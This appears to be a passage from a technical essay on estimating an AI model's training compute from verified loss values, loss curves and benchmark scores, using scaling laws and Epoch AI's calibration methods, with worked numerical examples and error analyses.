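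Developers today tend to deliberately train smaller models on more data than is compute-optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to serve, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports on 47 models trained on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality kept improving throughout that range. A rival who assumed compute-optimal training would mistake the 20-billion-parameter model in the table above for a 73-billion-parameter one and underestimate its compute by a factor of more than three.

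A rival who knows a developer's usual ratio of tokens to parameters can make a better estimate by using that ratio instead of assuming compute-optimal training. Videau and colleagues write that frontier developers typically keep this ratio fixed as they scale up. With a ratio of 100, for example, D equals 100N and the formula again has one unknown. A loss of 1.974 then implies about 35 billion parameters. One older model from the same developer, with published N and D, could be enough to calculate the ratio.

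### Why the estimate gets worse as models grow

On the compute-optimal path, the exponent 1/γ is about 5.6, so a 1% error in the reducible loss changes the compute estimate by about 5.6%. But the reducible loss is only a small part of the total loss, 0.157 out of 1.974 for Chinchilla. A 1% error in Chinchilla's reported loss is therefore an error of nearly 13% in its reducible loss, which changes the compute estimate by a factor of about two.

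An error of 0.01 in Chinchilla's loss gives a compute estimate between 4.1 × 10²³ and 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of 1.4 either way. The corresponding range for N is 61 to 88 billion, narrower than the 50 to 102 billion that came from knowing the token count. When D is known, the whole error goes into the estimate of N, whereas on the compute-optimal path it is split between N and D. The narrower range depends on the assumption that the model was trained on that path.

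Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, so a fixed error of 0.01 becomes a larger fraction of what remains.

| True compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Estimate if the loss is 0.01 too high | Estimate if the loss is 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²¹ | 0.401 | 1.15x too low | 1.15x too high |
| 6 × 10²³ | 0.156 | 1.4x too low | 1.4x too high |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.071 | 2.1x too low | 2.3x too high |
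| 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.047 | 2.9x too low | 3.8x too high |
| 10²⁷ | 0.042 | 3.3x too low | 4.7x too high |

The last two rows are the relevant ones for current frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a compute-optimal model would have about 2.3 trillion parameters and a loss of 1.864. With the usual error of 0.01, a rival would place the model's compute between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and its size between 1.3 and 4.6 trillion parameters. If the rival knew the token count instead, it would place the size between 0.9 and 10.8 trillion parameters, a range so wide that it is almost uninformative.

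The rival in the opening example, who saw a loss of 1.9, falls between these cases. If the agreed text behaved like DeepMind's, a compute-optimal run with this loss would use about 460 billion parameters, 7.7 trillion tokens and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of 0.01 would widen the compute estimate to a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rival would know the training run's order of magnitude, but if the training methods were even moderately better than the scaling law assumes, the rival couldn't tell whether the run exceeded the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

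The rival could estimate compute more precisely if the loss were reported to more decimal places. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, estimating compute to within a factor of 1.4 requires a loss accurate to 0.003 rather than 0.01. A developer might want to round the loss to prevent this.

Reporting the loss to more digits doesn't help if the scaling law is inaccurate. The calculation uses only the difference L − E, so an error in E matters as much as an equal error in the loss, and Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03. The largest runs are also far outside the range of the original experiments. Grok 4's estimated compute, for example, is more than 160,000 times the largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' nine fixed budgets. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Chinchilla law to the lower-compute runs in the recovered data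 and found that its predictions were noticeably worse for runs with up to 50 times more compute.

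## How wrong a loss-based estimate can be

An error of 0.01 in Chinchilla's reported loss changes its compute estimate by a factor of 1.4. Other errors can change the estimate much more. The constants in the scaling law are also estimates, and they apply only to one body of text and one way of training models.

### Constants that the data barely determine

The original and refitted Chinchilla laws are based largely on the same training runs but can give very different compute estimates. For a compute-optimal run with a loss of 1.974, the original constants give 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the refitted ones give about four times as much.

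The gap widens at lower losses. Under the refitted law, a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP reaches a loss of about 1.864. A rival who entered that loss into the original law would infer 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 150 times too low, and would conclude that one of the largest training runs in the world was below the EU AI Act's threshold.

A careful rival would avoid the original constants, which were mistaken, but the refitted ones are uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E, which is large compared with the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run's reducible loss of 0.047. Raising E by one standard error would multiply the rival's compute estimate by about 300, and lowering it by the same amount would divide the estimate by 16. These figures somewhat overstate the problem because the calculation holds the other four constants fixed. A fit with a higher E would need different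 values for those constants to match the same runs.

The uncertainty comes from the runs themselves rather than from reading the data off a chart. Besiroglu and colleagues had to infer losses from the colours of dots. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, used another chart in the Chinchilla paper, in which the height of each dot gives the loss, and decoded 115 runs from the coordinates stored in the file. They then refitted the law to many random resamples of these runs. Their confidence interval for the exponent that relates optimal model size to compute was about 0.045 wide, close to what Besiroglu and colleagues had found and more than 40 times the width in the original paper.

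Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far apart two fits can be when both match the data. They used four "scaling ladders", sets of training runs at increasing scale:

| Ladder | Runs used | Largest run (FLOP) | 300 times the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, an open research suite | 81 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 3 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 1 × 10²² | 3 × 10²⁴ |
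| Apple's runs on a public web dataset | 149 | 3.8 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

For each ladder, they first fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way, with a local search from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other sets of constants that matched the runs at least as well, and kept the two that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest run's compute, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. The two fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder, in the compute they required for the same loss. In every case, 300 times the largest run's compute is still far below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

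Part of this range exists because the usual search doesn't find the best fit. To show this, Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a program that divides the possible constants into boxes. After a change of variables, raising any constant raises every predicted loss, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions of any fit inside it. If a run's measured loss lies outside those limits, every fit in the box misses it by at least the gap. Combining the gaps across all the runs gives a minimum error for the box. If the program has already found a fit with a smaller error, it discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the test.

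This method guarantees that no fit elsewhere in the searched region is much better. It showed that the usual solutions had fitting errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. A rival who used the better fits could rule out some of the alternatives.

Better fitting doesn't always help, though. In an artificial example with ten data points and a simpler law, two fits certified to be within 1% of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they implied. Mlodozeniec and Frei made that example ambiguous on purpose by drawing the points from a curve with a bend. They lacked the resources to certify equally tight ranges for the four real ladders. The factors of 14 to 146 come from a local search for extreme fits, which may have missed some, so the true ranges are at least this wide. Because these factors compare the extremes, a rival who chose a fit near the middle would probably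 have a smaller error.

### Losses on different texts

Even perfect constants would be valid only for the text behind them. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six public datasets, 88 on each, with the same architecture and tokenizer throughout. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to each dataset separately. The last column below inverts their fits for a loss of 1.9, assuming a compute-optimal run:

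| Dataset used for training and measurement | Irreducible loss (E) | Compute implied by a loss of 1.9 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder (code) | 0.86 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| ProofPile 2 (mathematics and science) | 1.33 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| SmolLM Corpus (educational and synthetic text) | 1.55 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.00 | None is enough |
| SlimPajama (mixed, mostly web) | 2.01 | None is enough |
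| FineWeb (web pages) | 2.15 | None is enough |

A loss of 1.9 on DeepMind's text implied 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of a frontier model. The same loss could also come from a tiny model trained on code, but no model could reach it on web pages.

Fortunately for the rival, losses on different datasets are closely related. Brandfonbrener and colleagues paired models that had the same N and D but different training data, and found that their losses followed

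L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁,

where L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the two datasets, E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, for example, K is 0.63 and κ is 1.10, with floors of 1.97 and 0.85 in a slightly different version of the scaling law. A model with a loss of 2.5 on FineWeb-Edu then corresponds to one with a loss of 0.63 × 0.53^1.10 + 0.85 ≈ 1.16 on StarCoder.

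This means a scaling law can be translated to a new dataset with only a few training runs on that dataset. When a law was fitted to a full set of runs on one dataset and translated to a second using only eight runs there, it explained almost as much of the variation in loss as a law fitted to all 88 runs on the second dataset. A law fitted to the eight runs alone did worse, and on one dataset it explained less than half of the variation. The translation also held for models trained with 20 times more compute than any used in the fit.

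Agreeing on a public test text doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the developer's training data are still secret. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also evaluated their models on HellaSwag, a test in which the model has to recognise the right ending for a short passage, and recorded the loss on the correct endings. The estimated floor was 2.48 for models trained on code (StarCoder) and 2.08 for those trained on FineWeb. More scale would never close that gap, because a model can learn only a limited amount about everyday prose from code. Among the four datasets of mostly general text, the floors ranged from 2.08 to 2.12, and that spread of 0.04 is nearly as large as the reducible loss of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run.

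Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which training choices change the relationship between losses on different texts. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and changed the data, architecture, tokenizer and other settings separately. Changing the data shifted the relationship substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted it slightly. Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings made hardly any difference, and neither did replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture.

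A rival can therefore estimate a model's loss on one text from its loss on another without knowing the model's architecture, but needs some idea of the training data. The architecture can still change how much compute a model needs to reach either loss. Publishing losses on several texts would also reveal something about how the developer trained the model. For instance, a model with an unusually low loss on code, given its loss on web pages, probably trained on more code than usual.

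Tokenizers are an easier problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the choice of tokenizer usually had only a minor effect once losses were in bits per byte. But a rival who converts a loss per token must know the model's average token length. If tokens average 4.4 bytes rather than 4, the converted loss is 9% lower. That difference is larger than the reducible loss of the Chinchilla model, which is 8% of its total loss. If the verifier reports the loss per byte, the rival doesn't have to guess the model's average token length. The rival must also convert the scaling law by dividing E, A and B by ln 2 and by the bytes per token of the tokenizer used in the original fit, leaving the exponents unchanged.

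### Recipes that the law does not describe

The Chinchilla law describes dense models trained to predict text that is mostly unrepeated. Developers depart from this setup in several ways, some of which raise the estimate while others lower it.

A rival who assumes a compute-optimal run will misjudge the size and compute of a small model trained on more data than is compute-optimal. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras estimated the trade-off between size and compute when choosing how to train the Celerity model family. They estimated that a model trained on 234 tokens per parameter instead of 20 can reach the same loss with 62% fewer parameters and 67% more compute. Doubling the compute again would remove only another 11% of the original parameters.

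Mixture-of-experts designs can cause a much larger error. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, needed about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. This example assumes that DeepSeek's text and methods were otherwise like DeepMind's. If the model predicted text only as well as a dense model with its 49 billion active parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, its loss would be 1.933, and a rival assuming a dense, compute-optimal run would infer 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it did as well as a dense model with all 1.6 trillion parameters, its loss would be 1.868, and the rival would infer 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The real loss should fall between these two values, so the rival's estimate could be anywhere from a third of the true compute to more than 30 times as much.

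Repeated data usually make a training run look smaller than it was. The scaling law counts a second reading of a page as new data, but the model learns less from it, so the extra compute reduces the loss by less than the law predicts.

The estimate is instead too high if the verifier reports the loss on the training data, or if the agreed text has leaked into the training set. Among the most heavily trained Celerity models, the larger ones had a lower training loss late in training than Bergsma and colleagues expected from the smaller ones, but their held-out loss was as expected. A rival who relied on the training loss would have overestimated the larger models' scale.

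Synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, can lower or raise a model's loss at a given scale. A developer may use it to teach skills more efficiently, which lowers the loss. But a model trained mainly on synthetic textbook-style prose may predict ordinary web pages worse than its scale suggests, for the same reason that a model trained on code does.

In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The student can reach a lower loss than its own compute would normally allow, so the rival overestimates that compute. But the teacher also uses compute, which an estimate may or may not be meant to include. If a teacher with 30 billion parameters processes each of a 3-billion-parameter student's 1 trillion training tokens, its forward passes take 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP, while the student's own training takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Training the teacher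 may have taken much more compute than either. Bergsma and colleagues counted only the student's compute when comparing distilled models with Celerity, and noted that including the teacher's would make Celerity look better.

A loss measured after post-training is almost unusable for these calculations, because post-training usually makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The finished model may have a higher loss than its base model even though it used more compute. A rival therefore needs to know whether the verifier measured the base model or the finished one.

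### Repairing the estimate with known models

Most of these errors come from borrowing a law fitted to other people's models. A law fitted to the rival's own models on the agreed text would match both the text and a modern training recipe. If the rival already has a law for another text, the results of Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that eight small runs would be enough to translate it to the agreed text. Eight runs of the largest size in their main experiment would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

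A frontier developer can also compare the verified loss with the losses of its own large models, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from small ones by a factor of 300 or more. The remaining error comes from differences between its training recipe and the other developer's.

The rival can remove much of that difference by comparing models from the same developer. On the compute-optimal path,

C₂ / C₁ = [(L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E)]^(1/γ),

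where C₁ and L₁ are the compute and loss of an older model, C₂ and L₂ are those of a newer one, and γ is the exponent with which reducible loss falls as compute grows. The constants A and B have dropped out. If the developer uses more compute than the reference law would need, by the same factor for both models, that factor drops out too.

Suppose the older model has a loss of 1.95 and the newer one a loss of 1.90. The original and refitted Chinchilla laws give estimates of the newer model's compute that differ by a factor of 21. Their estimates of how much more compute it used than the older model, 4 times and 14 times, differ by a factor of only 3.5. If the older model's compute is public, the rival can multiply it by the estimated ratio and get a much better estimate of the newer model's compute.

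Two older models with known compute are better still, because the rival can then solve for E:

E = (r × L₂ − L₁) / (r − 1), where r = (C₂ / C₁)^γ.

A hypothetical developer's models follow the refitted law. The first two have losses of 1.95 and 1.90 and known compute of 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the third has a loss of 1.864 and secret compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival who wrongly used the original law's exponents, but solved for E in this way, would get E ≈ 1.801 and estimate 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the third model. The error falls from a factor of almost 150 to 1.3.

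This works only if the developer's methods stay the same. A new architecture or better data would lower the third model's loss, and the rival would mistake the improvement for extra compute. It also requires compute figures for the earlier models, and several frontier developers no longer publish such figures. Where they exist, though, the large errors from fitting small runs are a poor guide to how accurate a rival's estimate could be.

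### What a loss curve adds

A scheme that checks a model during training might publish the loss at several checkpoints, which would reveal considerably more than the final loss alone.

The simplest case is a run with a constant learning rate, the setting that determines how far each training step moves the parameters. The loss after t tokens is then roughly the loss that a run of t tokens would have ended with:

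L(t) ≈ E + A/N^α + B/t^β.

Between the halfway point and the end, only the last term changes, so

L(D/2) − L(D) ≈ (2^β − 1) × B/D^β.

The irreducible loss and the size penalty both cancel in this difference, so a rival can use it to estimate the number of training tokens, D, without knowing E or N. With the refitted constants, the difference for the Chinchilla model would be 0.0217, which gives D ≈ 1.4 trillion. An error of 0.002 in the difference would widen the estimate to between 1.1 and 1.8 trillion. The rival can then estimate N from the final loss, using the method for a known token count, but that step requires E.

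In real training runs, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the loss drop faster and changes the shape of the loss curve. The rival therefore needs to know what such curves look like in practice.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a striking regularity. They rescaled each run so that its length and its final reducible loss both equal 1:

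ℓ(x) = [L(xD) − E] / [L(D) − E],

where x is the fraction of training completed. For models of different sizes, all trained compute-optimally and with the same learning-rate schedule, the rescaled curves lay almost exactly on top of one another. They call this scaling collapse.

The Chinchilla law explains why this happens when the learning rate is constant. Because the size penalty makes up about 51% of the final reducible loss in every compute-optimal run, the rescaled curve is

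ℓ(x) ≈ 0.51 + 0.49 × x^(−β),

which doesn't contain N. Halfway through, the reducible loss should be 1.14 times its final value, whatever the model's size. For a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 16.2 trillion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal, it would be only 1.06 times. For Gopher, which had too little data for its size, it would be 1.21 times. The normalized curve thus tells a rival whether the run was compute-optimal, the assumption that a final loss alone forces the rival to make.

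Lowering the learning rate made the agreement even closer. Over much of the second half of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed less than repeated runs of the same model with different random seeds. Dividing by each run's own final loss removes much of the random variation that the late checkpoints share with the final result.

Departures from the common curve can show that a developer is scaling its models badly. When Qiu and colleagues increased the training data too quickly with model size, the final losses rose only slightly, but the curves clearly separated. In another experiment, they did not adjust the learning rate as the models grew, and the curves separated even among small models with nearly identical final losses. All of these models were small. The Transformers had 10 to 80 million parameters and predicted image tokens or chess moves, not ordinary text.

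Bergsma and colleagues found the same collapse in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Two of the three things that determined the shape of their curves were the number of tokens per parameter and the learning-rate schedule. With more tokens per parameter, the loss fell earlier and then stayed flat for longer. The final drop disappeared when the learning rate was constant, so a rival could probably tell from the curve whether the developer had lowered the rate and roughly when.

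The third was the optimizer's timescale, which measures how much of the training run still influences the parameters at any moment. It is equal to

batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × D),

where weight decay is a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. Changing the batch size, the learning rate or the weight decay had nearly the same effect on the curve if it changed the timescale by the same amount. A rival could therefore estimate the combination but not the separate settings, and some of the developer's method would stay private.

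Published loss curves already allow this kind of comparison. Bergsma and colleagues rescaled the curves of Meta's Llama 2 models and found that they did not collapse onto a single curve, because Meta had varied the number of tokens per parameter and the timescale across model sizes.

A loss curve can also reveal faults in training. In one run of the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model, the loss did not visibly rise until after 90% of training. Comparing its curve with the rescaled curve of a smaller model showed that the problem had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on a new allocation of computers. The team traced it to a numerical fault, fixed it and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

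The same comparison can predict a run's final loss. Bergsma and colleagues did this by matching the early part of large runs to complete curves predicted from models with 111 million parameters. The estimates let them pick a nearly optimal weight decay after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter one. A rival who saw checkpoint losses as the verifier confirmed them, and who could guess the three things that shape the curve, might know roughly how good the new model would be long before training finished.

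## Estimating training compute from benchmark scores

A rival may never see a frontier model's loss, but nearly every developer publishes benchmark scores, which tend to rise with training compute. The rival can therefore fit a curve to models whose compute is public, then use it to estimate the compute of a model for which the figure is undisclosed. Epoch AI has done this for several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

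### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, recommends the method for cases where details of the architecture, data and hardware are all scarce. The first step is to build a calibration set of models with known training compute and scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA. For each benchmark, Epoch AI then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near the score for guessing, rises, and flattens near the maximum. With x as the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a curve of this kind is

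score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))),

where k sets the steepness and x₀ the midpoint. To estimate the compute of a secret model, a reader solves for x:

x = x₀ + (1/k) × ln[(score − floor) / (ceiling − score)].

Each benchmark gives its own estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median.

Models trained with better methods reach the same score with less compute, so the estimate depends on which models are used for calibration. To estimate the compute of 2024 models, Epoch AI calibrated only on models that scored at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. It thought the models with undisclosed compute were probably more efficient than Llama 3, but nobody can check this without knowing their compute. If such a model was also more efficient than the rest of the calibration set, the estimate is too high. Epoch AI therefore declined to apply the curves to Gemini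 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, after methods had improved.

To measure the method's accuracy, Epoch AI removed models of known compute from the calibration set, refitted the curves and estimated the missing values.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Fold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6x |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1x |
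| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9x |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5x |
| Whole Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1x |
| Whole Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2x |
| Whole Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2x |

The average error was 2.2x, with a 90% interval of 1.1x to 5.0x. That is a good result for a method that needs only published scores, but the test used few models, all from the same period and all of which had passed the efficiency filter. The worst estimate was for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model that was unusually efficient for its time.

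The last step is to combine the benchmark-based estimate with what is known about the developer's hardware. Epoch AI's figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, draws on both benchmark scores and reports about Google's chips. Hardware evidence can also rule out an estimate that exceeds what the developer's chips could deliver.

Epoch AI's database labels its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative". It also has two narrower confidence bands, "Likely" (within 10x of the true value) and "Confident" (within 3x), each meant as a 90% interval. An interval that reaches 5.0x is too wide for "Confident" but well within the range for "Likely".

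A proper test would require a developer to disclose the compute of a model that Epoch AI had estimated from scores alone, and Epoch AI's list of the largest models records no such disclosure. The closest available check uses a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI's curves give an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that model. From a similar comment about the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for 3.5 Sonnet falls within that range, but so would one two and a half times higher or lower.

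### Families of models and their efficiency

Research on why benchmark scores track training compute also explains when they fail to track it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, covering areas such as knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then looked for weighted combinations of the eight scores that captured the most variation between models. One combination, roughly an average of all eight, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation.

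Within each family, this general capability score, S, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ × log₁₀(C) + ν.

Compute explained more than 90% of the variation within a family, but θ and ν differed from family to family. A capability score of 0.3 takes about 4.9 × 10²² FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen, 2.2 × 10²³ for Llama 2 and 3.6 × 10²³ for the UAE's Falcon, according to Ruan and colleagues' fitted lines. A rival who knew the score but used the wrong family's line could misestimate the compute by a factor of seven.

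Ruan and colleagues expressed every model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. Any compute estimate from benchmark scores is likewise relative, because it gives the compute that the calibration models' developers would have needed to reach those scores.

When a single developer keeps its methods fixed, scores are much more predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. With 20 training tokens per parameter, accuracy Q followed

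−ln Q = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Solving for compute gives

C = [A / (−ln Q)]^(1/α).

A scaling law fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2 percentage points. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

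A rival could also convert the score to a loss, then apply a scaling law for loss. Krajewski and colleagues found that such two-step predictions had more than three times the relative error of the direct law, because mistakes in the first step carry over into the second.

These results come from base models trained by one recipe, so they apply more to a developer inferring compute for its own models than to a rival inferring it for someone else's. The training data also mattered greatly. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on ordinary web text alone, programming and mathematics scores stayed at chance level even in the largest such run (6 × 10²¹ FLOP), so a rival could infer almost nothing about compute from them.

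### A worked example with GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain (2025) found that scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose that a verifier confirms a score of 50%. Even if the curve were exactly right, a test with so few questions measures ability imprecisely. Treating the questions as independent, the standard error is

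√(0.5 × 0.5 / 198) ≈ 0.036,

or about 3.5 percentage points. At 12 points per tenfold increase, this changes the compute estimate by a factor of 10^(3.5/12) ≈ 2. For a 95% interval, the rival has to allow for about twice the standard error, which makes the factor almost 4. Running the test many times and averaging would remove the randomness in the model's answers, but not the luck of which 198 questions the authors chose.

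Differences between developers add far more error, as some of Epoch AI's own measurements show:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.1 × 10²³ | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| DBRX | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |

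DeepSeek-V2 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4. A rival who knew GPT-4's compute and applied the 12-point slope would infer that DeepSeek-V2 used 5.6 times as much. According to Epoch AI's figures, it used about a twentieth, so the estimate would be too high by a factor of nearly 120.

As with losses, comparing models from the same developer works much better, at least within one generation. Llama 3.1 405B scored 6 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which implies 3.2 times the compute. The true ratio is 4.8, so the estimate is off by a factor of only 1.5. But Llama 3.1 70B scored 7 points higher than Llama 3 70B, which would imply nearly four times the compute, even though the two models have the same listed compute. Some of that gap may be sampling error, and the rest probably comes from changes in training that added little compute.

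Using several benchmarks reduces sampling error but does less to correct for differences in efficiency, because a developer with better data or methods tends to score higher on all of them. A benchmark whose scores rise faster with compute doesn't necessarily give a better estimate either. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, Denain found that scores rose 17 points per tenfold increase in compute but were much more scattered around the trend.

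### The least compute likely to reach a score

A rival may care more about a lower bound on a model's training compute than about the best estimate. If almost no model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP reaches a certain score, a model that does reach it probably used more. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) designed the curves in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* to help developers plan, but the curves can also be used to estimate this lower bound.

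The researchers used the scores of about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and evaluated about 2,400 more themselves. Most of the models were openly released base models that outsiders had trained further. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted a sigmoid curve, called a capability boundary, that 98% of models at any given compute should score on or below. They did not use the best score at each level of compute, because it depends on how many people tried and is sensitive to cheating. The fitting method penalises the curve about 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing above it by the same amount, which pushes the curve towards the top of the range of scores.

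| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied, difficult reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning over several steps | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

The table implies that a model scoring above 56% on MMLU-Pro probably used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training. If the secret model is typical of the models used to fit the curve, this minimum will be correct 98% of the time. The score doesn't give a similar maximum, because many models score far below what their compute would allow.

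To test whether the boundaries hold for newer models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted the curves on one and checked them on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models exceeded the boundary. A good result here doesn't mean the curve estimates compute precisely. Averaged over all six benchmarks, a flat boundary that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

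The 98% is also less reassuring for the models that a verification agreement would cover, because most of the leaderboard entries are modified versions of small models such as Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A leading laboratory has better data and spends far more effort on post-training, so its models could well exceed the boundary at their true compute. The supposed minimum would then be too high.

### Why current models are harder to read

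Epoch AI validated its procedure on models that answered almost immediately and scored well below the maximum. Many of today's leading models take longer to answer and score close to the maximum.

A high score alone makes a compute estimate less precise, because a sigmoid flattens as it approaches its ceiling. For example, a curve from 0 to 100% that rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint rises only 2.3 points per tenfold increase at a score of 95%. The standard error on 198 questions also shrinks, to about 1.5 points, but not enough to compensate, so the error in compute grows from 2x at the midpoint to almost 5x.

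The ceiling may also be lower than 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for most of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A score of 50% was therefore close to the highest possible, and a rival who assumed the curve continued to 100% would greatly underestimate the model.

New benchmarks help distinguish the strongest models again, but each is useful only for a while. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the index, raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points if the benchmark has a shallow slope and about 13 if it has a steep one. Epoch AI places GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162. A shallow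 benchmark could therefore have distinguished models throughout the three years between those releases, while a steep one would have given finer distinctions over about a third of that index range.

The index makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute. A rival could fit index scores against compute as easily as scores from a single benchmark, but would still have to guess the developer's efficiency.

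Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between compute and scores most clearly in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimated that, between the earliest and latest releases in their data, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A small model can now come close to the top mathematics score, so a high score no longer implies a large pretraining run. Much of the gain probably comes from post-training, since base models scored far below the boundary for post-trained models on MATH Level 5.

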